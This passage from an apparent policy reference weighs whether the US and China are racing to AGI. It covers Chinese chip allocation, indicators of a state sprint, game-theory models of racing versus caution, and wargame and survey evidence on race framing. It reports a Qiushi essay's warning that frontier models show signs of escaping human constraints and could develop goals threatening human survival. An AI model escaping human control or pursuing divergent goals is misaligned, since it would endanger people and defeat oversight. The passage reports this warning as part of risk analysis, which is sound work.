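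The chip shortage also makes China's intentions harder to infer. A government with no interest in AGI would not order a sprint to build it, but neither, yet, would one that badly wanted AGI and could not get enough chips. The second government would build chip factories, make its models more efficient and wait, which is what China is doing. Qian thinks the shortage may even have shaped what Chinese researchers believe, because a theory in which AGI depends on robots and factories makes China's strengths matter more and its lack of chips matter less. She adds that American beliefs may be just as convenient, since a country with abundant chips has an incentive to believe that chips are decisive.

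### A warning in the Party's theory journal

On November 16, 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). In one sentence, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

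According to Thibodeau, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not mean AI that improves itself.

The essay gives some support to the more cautious reading. When Qing Yuan says that AI must always remain under human control, the wording closely follows a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July, which ChinaTalk quotes in English. Qing Yuan does not attribute the warning about survival to Xi, and it takes up only one sentence in a long paragraph that also covers fake recordings of politicians, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. However, on November 27, *Qiushi*'s website ran a condensed version of the essay, *What Practical Challenges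 Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), which repeats the warning word for word. This shows that the editors were comfortable with the warning, but it is not a second, independent statement of it.

Qing Yuan recommends shared research on AI safety, more help for developing countries and firm red lines, and suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. The essay also attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. It does not propose slowing AI development. In September, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, had similarly described Beijing as taking the dangers seriously but holding that Americans are free to stop if they are afraid of what they are building.

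The essay complicates both sides of the argument. A government that believes an intelligence explosion could kill everyone has a strong reason to want limits, which helps the critics of racing. But the essay also undercuts an idea many Americans had found reassuring, that Chinese officials did not believe in intelligence explosions. Aschenbrenner's warning about treaties also applies, because the same belief gives a government a reason to cheat.

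### Why intent is hard to infer

The Chinese government could be hiding an AGI program, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists. Katzke and Futerman think a large program would be hard to conceal in the United States. It would be just as hard to conceal in China, but a small program might stay hidden.

Public statements are not much more reliable, because speakers often address several audiences at once. Z.AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, explained his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company went public. Liang's leaked remarks were private, but he was talking to investors, who may also like to hear about AGI. Scientists seeking government money have the opposite incentive. Qian finds that state-backed laboratories present AGI research as a contribution to the AI+ plan because that is what officials want to fund. As a result, some people in China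 talk about AGI without doing much to build it, while others work on it under another name. *Qiushi*'s essay has a foreign audience too, since it presents China as a champion of developing countries while Beijing is promoting a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

The question is hard to answer mainly because most of what China does would make sense whether or not it was racing for AGI. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst sees a 20 percent chance that Beijing has secretly decided to sprint for AGI, and then learns that China is spending heavily on chip factories. If the analyst thinks this spending was 95 percent likely in a sprint and 90 percent likely if Beijing only wants a strong chip industry, the chance of a sprint rises to about 21 percent. Suppose the analyst instead learns that the government has taken the best chips from several companies and given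 them to one laboratory. If this was 60 percent likely in a sprint and 5 percent likely otherwise, the chance rises from 20 to 75 percent. If the analyst looks carefully and finds that this has not happened, the chance falls to just under 10 percent.

Most of Johnson's many documents, like the chip factories, are weak evidence of a race, because they would also exist in a country that wanted leading industries but had no plan to reach AGI first. Some of the evidence against a race is weak too, because a government preparing to race for AGI would probably still subsidize robots and urge hospitals to use AI.

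### Signs that would separate a sprint from industrial policy

Useful indicators are things that a government would do in a sprint and would probably avoid otherwise, because they are expensive or unpopular.

| What to watch | In a sprint for AGI | In ordinary industrial policy | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best chips | The state gathers them in one or two laboratories | Companies and provinces build their own clusters | Spread among many users |
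| Model weights | The leading laboratories stop publishing them | Companies publish them to win users | Still published, though regulators have reportedly discussed limits on foreign access |
| National plans | AGI has its own budget and deadline | Targets cover adoption and output | AGI is something to "explore", and the AI+ plan has the milestones |
| Researchers | Leading scientists stop publishing and traveling | They publish and look for investors | More papers on self-improving AI |
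| Use of computing power | Internal research comes first, even if customers have to wait | Paying customers come first | Little public evidence |

A single sign that China is racing for AGI could be misleading. Regulators might restrict foreign access to a model because it is good at hacking, and a company might stop publishing weights to charge for them. Several such changes within a few months would be much harder to explain as ordinary policy. It would help if Washington tracked the inputs to AGI, as Stokes proposes, especially if analysts followed who gets the chips as well as how many China has.

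Beijing could also change its mind. Qian quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who was glad in December 2025 that China did not seem convinced about AGI, but feared what might happen if it became convinced late, when catching up would cost more. A change in how China allocates chips would probably be the best early warning. Officials can easily give speeches or relabel research grants, but a government that took computing power away from Alibaba's customers would lose revenue, anger a powerful company and slow the spread of AI that it has spent years promoting.

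## Are the rivals in a prisoner's dilemma?

The United States has to choose how fast to develop AGI without being sure whether China is racing to build it. Many advocates of racing think this uncertainty doesn't matter, because going faster is better either way. That is true if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on how large the prize is, how dangerous it is to rush, and how much the loser still gets.

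### The RAND model

In the model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that gives up some safety work. Exactly one of them then builds AGI. The winner gets A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting AGI that someone else built. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability x, which is below one-half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse and war.

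One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so holding back only lowers its chance of winning. If the rival is cautious, accelerating improves the country's chances but brings on the danger. It is worth doing if

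(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The first bracket is the extra chance of winning that a country gets by accelerating, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. When this inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. When the left side is smaller than c, mutual caution is also stable, because neither country gains by abandoning it alone.

Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 12. The only difference between the two columns below is what the loser gets:

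| Outcome for one country | Loser gets 20 | Loser gets 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 60 | 80 |
| It accelerates, rival is cautious | 64 | 76 |
| It is cautious, rival accelerates | 32 | 60 |
| Both accelerate | 48 | 68 |

In the first column, the left side of the inequality is 16. Cheating on a cautious rival yields 64 instead of 60, so both countries accelerate and end up with 48 each. In the second column, the left side is 8. Cheating yields 76 instead of 80, so an agreement to be cautious could hold. With these numbers, cheating is no longer the better choice once the loser gets 40.

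A scenario probably rules out a stable one-time agreement if it leaves the loser of the race at the winner's mercy, but it allows one if a fast follower can still enjoy most of the benefits. Pavel and colleagues call their Corked Bottle treaty a prisoner's dilemma, but readers cannot check this because the scenario does not specify how much worse it is to come second.

Like the loser's payoff, the assumed effect of haste on a country's chance of winning can change the game. If haste raised that chance by only 5 percentage points, the left side would be 4 even in the first column, and nobody would gain by cheating.

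### How much trust caution needs

Two countries may not reach mutual caution even when it is stable. In the second column, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because it gets 68 by accelerating and 60 by being cautious. Below is a calculation, original to this reference, of how confident a country must be that its rival will be cautious for caution to be the better choice.

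Let q be the probability that the rival is cautious. Accelerating gains the country (0.5 − x)(A − B) in better odds, whatever the rival does. It adds the cost c only if the rival would otherwise have kept the world safe, which has probability q. Caution is therefore the better choice if

q > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

In the second column, the formula gives 8 divided by 12, so a government would hold back only if it put the chance of its rival's caution above two-thirds. At 60 percent it would accelerate, even though it wanted both sides to be careful. If inspections raised its confidence to 70 percent, it would hold back, although the payoffs had not changed. In the first column, the formula gives 16 divided by 12, which is greater than 1, so the government would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious.

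Aschenbrenner argues that any government convinced enough of AGI's power to fear an accident would also be tempted to break a treaty. Under the formula, if a government doubles its estimates of both the danger and the gap between winning and losing, the required trust stays at two-thirds. Taking AGI more seriously makes a treaty harder to keep only if the government's estimate of the gap rises by a larger factor than its estimate of the danger.

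### Playing more than once

Governments can also change pace when they see what a rival is doing. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. They examine a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries are cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate in every round after that.

This can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first column, leaving aside for now any income the countries earn before AGI arrives, lasting caution is worth 60. A country that cheats expects 64 if AGI arrives in the same round, but only 48 if it does not, because the rival then speeds up too. If the chance of AGI arriving in that round is 50 percent, cheating is worth 56, which is less than caution. Cheating is worth more than caution only if the chance is above 75 percent.

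A round here is best understood as the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. If that takes three months, what matters is how likely AGI is to arrive in that time. Quick detection helps by shortening the round.

The income countries earn from AI before AGI arrives also affects whether they cooperate. Cooperation becomes easier if two countries earn more when both are cautious than when both rush, perhaps because customers trust cautiously developed AI more. It becomes harder if a country that accelerates alone can earn a lot before its rival reacts.

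Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving is the same in every round, but acknowledge that it may rise. If it does, cooperation could collapse. Suppose both governments knew that the chance would pass 75 percent in 2030. Both would plan to accelerate then, so the threat to accelerate in 2030 could not deter either from cheating in the round before. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier round, so cooperation would collapse at the start. This is less likely if nobody knows when the last round will come. Cooperation also need not collapse when the loser gets 60, because a government then gains nothing by cheating on a cautious rival, even in the last round.

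Hidden progress is also dangerous. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster starts when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes. If it is high, it is no longer stable for both companies to race. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

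They then suppose that nobody sees a company's new system until it is deployed. This lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. In part of the middle range, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can.

Root is much less optimistic about repeated play. Root's RAND paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries choose sabotage, then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. One possible reason for the difference is that a threat to punish cheating works only if the victim can still carry it out, and a country that loses its data centers in the first round cannot do much in the second. Root's last version adds risks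 that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, which could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on stopping the spread of AGI.

### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side would rather cooperate but will race if it expects the other to race. The second column of the RAND example is a trust dilemma.

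In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 1 + q for racing. A country should therefore hold back if q is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work.

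The RAND example needed a probability of two-thirds, but another trust dilemma could need a much higher or lower one, and therefore a very different treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum advise readers of such tables to look at the order of the payoffs and give little weight to the exact numbers. The order is enough to identify the game, but the size of the gaps between payoffs determines how much verification a treaty needs.

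The 11 percent figure depends on a country gaining very little by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman argue that the gain is small because racing risks war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home, and they assume that states put survival first. In the earlier illustration, a country that went ahead had a 76 percent chance of avoiding all three dangers. If disaster is worth 0 and safe coexistence is worth 10, racing alone is better than coexistence once victory is worth more than about 13. On these values, a government that wants only security is in a trust dilemma, but one that values dominance a third more than security is in a prisoner's dilemma.

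*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care about relative power. In its formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues always loses by this measure. But the formula leaves out the danger of losing control, which amounts to setting c at zero in the RAND model. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate threat and misaligned AI as a future one. Some leaders may well have those priorities, but that does not show that racing makes their countries safer.

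*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, puts the danger back in. It assumes that if both sides pause, nobody builds superintelligence. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a catastrophe, and d the chance that the winner loses control. Racing against a paused rival then pays only if

d < W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a pause makes sense once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. The threshold would be as high as 50 percent only for someone who thought the harm of a catastrophe was no greater than the benefit of winning.

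This formula leaves out how bad it is to lose, which was the deciding factor in the RAND model. Countries that cooperate in the RAND model still build AGI, though cautiously, and one of them still comes second, whereas in the forum post cooperating means pausing, so nobody builds it. Fear of losing still matters in the forum post because it raises the trust a country needs before it will pause. But a complete halt and a safer race are different games, and a government could sensibly agree to one and refuse the other.

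*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, with a "suicide region" where rivals race even though each expects to end up worse off. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

The RAND model can produce the same trap. Suppose the loser gets 20 and c is 100. If both countries accelerate, each expects −40, but one that held back alone would expect −56, so neither slows down. Mutual caution is also stable. It is worth 60 to each country, and a country will choose caution if it sees just a 16 percent chance that its rival will too. A pause that changes what each government expects of the other could therefore end the race without changing the payoffs. The objection to voluntary pauses is sound in a one-time prisoner's dilemma but not in a trust dilemma like this one.

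### When knowing more is dangerous

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In that paper's model, each team has a level of capability and decides how much of its safety work to keep. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster then depends only on how much safety work the winner kept. If it kept 70 percent, the chance is 30 percent.

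The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At half enmity, it is worth half as much as winning. The formulas give the following chances of disaster if the largest possible advantage in capability counts for as much as dropping all safety work:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
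|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher payoff for the loser in the RAND model. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. If everyone can see that the leader is only slightly ahead, the leader has to cut safety until the second team no longer gains by cutting its own. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.2 in capability keeps only 20 percent of full safety.

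In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another, so knowing their rivals' progress can only tell them how hard they have to race. The advice to make progress visible applies to repeated games, where a country needs to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement. Ideally, inspectors would report that a data center was within the agreed limit without revealing how close its owner was to superintelligence. This may be hard, because the computing power and research they would examine are also the best evidence of who is ahead.

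### Unequal rivals and more than one winner

Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and, if they move at the same speed, the same chance of winning. This does not fit a contest in which the United States has more chips and leads by several months. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model a leader and a laggard. Each can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its work safe, which lowers its chance of winning.

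By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, equal rivals are in a trust dilemma if the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Under the same assumptions, if the leader would win 90 percent of the time at equal speed, it should pause whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and gains little by taking risks. The laggard should race whatever the leader does, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". More trust would not help, because the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

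If a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good, the laggard prefers to pause once the leader does. The leader pauses in any case, so both pause. A large lead can therefore make restraint easier or harder, depending on how much the laggard fears a catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the worry that laggards will develop AI less safely. Export controls that push China further behind could have this effect, although they also limit what China can achieve by hurrying.

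The assumption that exactly one country builds AGI is just as doubtful. If the loser keeps going and builds its own system a few months later, B is probably higher than in a world with one permanent winner. A second hurried program also adds a second chance of disaster, but the RAND model subtracts 12 units for danger whether one country accelerates or both do. Suppose it subtracted 12 if one accelerates and 22 if both do. In the column where the loser gets 60, joining a race would then gain a country 8 units through better odds of winning but add 10 units of danger. Caution would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the countries would not need to trust each other.

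Another change makes caution harder to justify. The RAND model subtracts c from both countries' payoffs even if the cautious one wins and builds the safer AGI. If it subtracted c only when the hurried country won, hurrying against a cautious rival would yield 79.6, almost as much as the 80 from mutual caution, and a country would need to be about 92 percent sure of its rival's caution before choosing caution itself. Both versions are reasonable. The original fits the risk that a race causes a war before anyone builds AGI, while the changed version fits the risk of a badly designed system, which is dangerous only if someone finishes it.

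### Beliefs and companies

The two governments may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose that, in the second column, Washington puts the danger at 12 and Beijing puts it at 6. Beijing then sees a gain of 8 from haste and a loss of only 6, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma while Washington sees a trust dilemma. If Washington knows this, it will expect Beijing to accelerate and will do the same. Better inspections would only confirm Washington's fears. Before a treaty could hold, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that the danger was greater, perhaps by sharing evidence from its own accidents.

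Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite polls, warnings by scientists, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the safety institutes that followed. This is better evidence of growing concern than of a willingness to stop, since a government can found a safety institute and race at the same time. It is also weak evidence of a change in the ratio that matters, perceived danger to perceived prize, because many governments came to see AI as a greater prize in the same years.

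The least realistic assumption may be that states decide how fast AI develops. Abraham and colleagues assume each country sets the pace for its companies, but most of the race to AGI is among private American firms, and the US government cannot promise caution that it has no power to impose. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

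Trust is also harder to establish when there are more companies. Suppose a company will be cautious only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its competitors will be. If it has three competitors and thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of being cautious, the chance that all of them are is about 73 percent, which is enough. With five competitors, the chance falls to 59 percent, so the company accelerates even though it trusts each competitor as much as before. A law that bound every American developer would remove most of this doubt at home. It would also let the American government make China a credible offer. Chinese officials have little reason to slow their own companies in return for a promise that OpenAI or Google could ignore.

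## Do race scenarios make governments race?

In a trust dilemma, a government that expects its rival to accelerate has good reason to accelerate too, even if it has misjudged the rival. Critics of the race framing fear that scenarios, speeches and lobbying create this expectation and so help cause the race they describe. To test this, researchers would have to compare officials who hear the race story with similar officials who do not. Nobody has published such a comparison for AGI, so the evidence comes from role-playing exercises, surveys of the public and the history of American policy.

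### The Two Moonshots exercise

The most relevant exercise is RAND's Two Moonshots, which Predd and colleagues described in October 2025. It is part of a series on AGI crises. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reports that the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year.

Each session takes two hours and needs no preparation. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another exercise in the series, in which 10 to 16 people act as members or advisers of the National Security Council, 12 to 18 months in the future. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Experts brief the group on a crisis, the group discusses what the president should do, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later work out which judgments the recommendations depended on.

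In the six runs of Two Moonshots, the crisis was a $200 billion Chinese program to reach AGI within 12 months, followed by an American company's claim that it had already reached AGI. Participants had to judge whether either was credible. They often favored more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to classified data.

Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage were more aggressive and took more seriously options that would help American AI but could destabilize relations with China. Those who worried most about safety leaned toward an understanding with China.

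The belief and the recommendation went together, but these findings do not show that one caused the other. For example, 30 years of planning for war with China might lead a retired admiral both to expect AGI to be decisive and to want a tough response. Or someone who already wanted a tough response might find the first-mover argument convincing because it supported one. RAND did not assign the beliefs at random, so it could not separate these explanations.

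RAND also told every group in the first turn that China was racing to build AGI. No group got a version in which China was instead putting ordinary AI into factories or offering to negotiate, so the exercise cannot show how much of the participants' aggression came from the premise of a race.

The Robot Insurgency exercise shows officials changing course when the script changes. It opens with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and might have to mobilize around Taiwan. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack. In all four runs, participants then called cooperation with other countries, including China, vital, and wished Washington had set up a back channel with Beijing beforehand.

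But these participants were responding to new facts about who had attacked them, as any sensible adviser would. Critics of race framing complain that officials act on an assumption nobody has established.

### Experiments with the public

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, used a survey experiment to test messages about an AI race on ordinary Americans. Some respondents read an article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and a control group read no article. The message about staying ahead barely changed respondents' views. The warning quoting Elon Musk reduced support for more spending on military AI by 27 percent, but the one quoting Stephen Hawking had little effect.

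Everyone in the GovAI survey, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The survey therefore measured only the effect of a further message, and does not show that race talk is harmless. A fair test of the framing would need a group that had not been told about a race. The two warnings also had different effects, which suggests that the speaker or the exact wording mattered, or that one of the results was a fluke.

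A pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, suggests that a frightening scenario might make people more hopeful about cooperation. It recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of the forum LessWrong. About half imagined being president while China prepared to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI, and 38 percent of them authorized a strike. Those who had imagined the scenario then gave higher probabilities than the others to four kinds of cooperation with China over the next century. Their average estimate for mutual inspections of laboratories was 28 percent, compared with 23 percent for the others. The sample was small and unusual, and a person can expect cooperation without supporting it. But the result suggests that a race scenario could work as a warning.

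*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is about how people behave once they are racing. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often they chose unsafe development, but they chose it more often after their opponent had done so. If governments behave similarly, believing that a rival is already developing unsafely could influence them more than a warning about the danger. However, the finding about opponents came from an exploratory analysis after the experiment's planned tests had failed. All the players also knew they were in a race.

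### How the story spread in Washington

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. According to a New Yorker report it cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones.

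In 2021, a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, names several people who worked on the controls after working for Georgetown's CSET, the White House science office or Schmidt's commission.

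The testimony, the commission's report, the appointments and the export controls are all on record. The claim that officials imposed the controls to win a race to AGI is partly an inference. Transformer says that concern about AGI was part of the motive, but also that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who criticize the race story in The Wire China, say only that the controls were "reportedly" motivated in part by the goal of leading in AGI. Officials could also have wanted to slow China's military modernization, which would have been reason enough to restrict chips.

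SCSP, a think tank founded by Schmidt, wrote its *AGI Memo* (2025) for Donald Trump's transition team. The memo said that China had at least two national programs openly aiming for AGI, while the United States had none. The two programs were research institutes in Beijing that do study AGI, but a reader could easily have pictured something closer to a Manhattan Project.

Officials then used the same story to justify nearly opposite policies. Many in the Biden administration wanted to win by keeping advanced chips from China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. He also said that DeepSeek's success showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump had promised to revoke it before DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was using the race to justify a decision Trump had already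 made.

Companies use the story in much the same way. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a state bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

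These campaigns are well documented, but their effect on decisions is not. California's governor vetoed the bill, for example, but gave other reasons. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, comes closer to showing influence. It finds that company representatives linked lightly regulated AI with American values, and that several senators then took up the idea. The senators may have been persuaded, or they may have welcomed an argument for what they already believed.

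Transformer's account also comes from an interested party. Its writer co-wrote an academic paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the story's main critics. Transformer discloses that its largest funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded CSET and RAND. The account lists both among the organizations that seem to have shaped Biden's policy.

### Has the story changed China's behavior?

If race talk is self-fulfilling, it must also affect Beijing. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes a feedback loop in which American restrictions push China to speed up, and points to a $47.5 billion Chinese chip fund announced in May 2024. China had created the first two such funds in 2014 and 2019, before the export controls of 2022, so it would probably have kept spending on chips even without the controls, though they may have made it spend more. The controls also did China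 material harm, so its response to them does not show how it would respond to words alone.

Samm Sacks gives a more direct example from an AI conference in Shanghai, which she was attending in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it describes how race talk could weaken restraint even without an order from Beijing to speed up AI development.

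*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar language in China, where a computer scientist wrote in the *People's Daily* that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. It cites scholars who think security competition has also made Chinese regulators more lenient. Some Chinese officials would probably have seen a race even if no American had mentioned one.

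### The missile gap

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the scare that followed is a useful test of whether an exaggerated threat can speed up an arms race.

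American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Although the United States was ahead, Kennedy's government went ahead with a large buildup, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the American buildup had affected what the Soviet Union built.

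Rendall and colleagues liken today's technology lobbying to earlier exaggerations of foreign threats, citing the political scientist Jack Snyder. Snyder argued that groups that profit from an assertive foreign policy can convince the public of a myth about the enemy, and that leaders may come to believe it. Altman's claim about a Chinese AGI Manhattan Project fits this pattern. The missile gap also suggests that correcting an error may not stop a buildup, because planners can start worrying about what the rival might do next.

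The comparison with the missile gap fails in several other ways. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles, whereas Beijing mostly presents AI as a tool for industry. Americans in 1960 thought they were behind, but today they know they are several months ahead and fear losing that lead. The missile gap was also an error about numbers, which satellite photographs could correct, but a photograph of a data center cannot show whether the government plans to use it to reach AGI first. The Air Force would not have bought missiles without a Soviet threat, but American companies would still have customers for AI if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

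### Race talk without a government sprint

Race scenarios do not seem to reliably make governments race. The U.S.-China Commission called for a crash AGI program in November 2024, and two years later the U.S. government still has no AGI project of its own. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht gives an example from January 2025, when Trump presented Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing power for OpenAI. Trump could easily have called it a military victory over China, but he talked almost entirely about its civilian benefits and risks.

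Some researchers have nevertheless begun planning for a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the commission's request and considers a future in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. Such planning could prevent a disaster if the project ever happens, but it could also make the project seem more normal, a shift that worries Leicht.

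People who study first-mover advantage do not always favor racing either. RAND's Mitre and Predd put a decisive "wonder weapon" first on their list of AGI's security problems in February 2025. Fourteen months later, RAND published the Rideout strategy, in which Frelinger and Mueller call an all-out race a serious risk to national security. RAND's attention to first-mover advantage had not committed it to racing, though the two papers have different authors, so this was not a change of mind. Schmidt, who had warned about China as chairman of the national commission, likewise helped write the 2025 paper that opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

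Talk of an AI race has not stopped diplomacy. In June 2026, lawmakers from both parties were still calling for America to keep its lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). That autumn, Trump and Xi nonetheless set up a formal dialogue on AI. Because they agreed on no limits to AGI development, the dialogue is weak evidence about whether talk of a race makes real restraint harder.

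This history suggests that race scenarios have had only a modest effect. They have helped people argue for chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. They have not led governments into an all-out race, though they may have made the race between companies harder to slow down.

### The experiment nobody has run

RAND could test how race scenarios affect officials by running the same exercise with different premises and assigning groups to them at random. Wargame designers already do this. In *Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2019), 28 people with military experience formed seven teams and decided how to respond after an American aircraft was shot down. Four teams were told that it was a drone, and three that it had carried a crew of four, all of whom had died. All three teams that had lost a crew planned airstrikes, and none of the drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made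 no difference and three teams were going to plan airstrikes anyway, chance would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used the method on a larger scale, with 580 players in 115 teams. They varied whether a team could hack its enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the enemy, because overconfidence encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces. Fear of being hacked did not push teams toward a preemptive nuclear strike. An AGI version of the experiment might likewise show that officials become more reckless when they expect to gain a decisive advantage than when they fear a rival will gain one.

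A redesigned Two Moonshots could keep the American company's announcement and vary two other things, China's behavior and the experts' advice about how long a lead would last:

| What China is doing | Experts expect a lasting lead | Experts expect rivals to catch up within months |
|---|---|---|
| Running a $200 billion crash program | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Offering a joint limit with inspections | Version 3 | Version 4 |

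Before the first session, the researchers would decide how to score the recommendations, for instance by whether a team wanted to skip safety tests, sabotage Chinese laboratories or open talks. Scorers should not know which version a team had played. Participants would also state their views on AGI and China in advance, so that the researchers could see whether the premise changed their minds or only gave them new arguments for views they already held.

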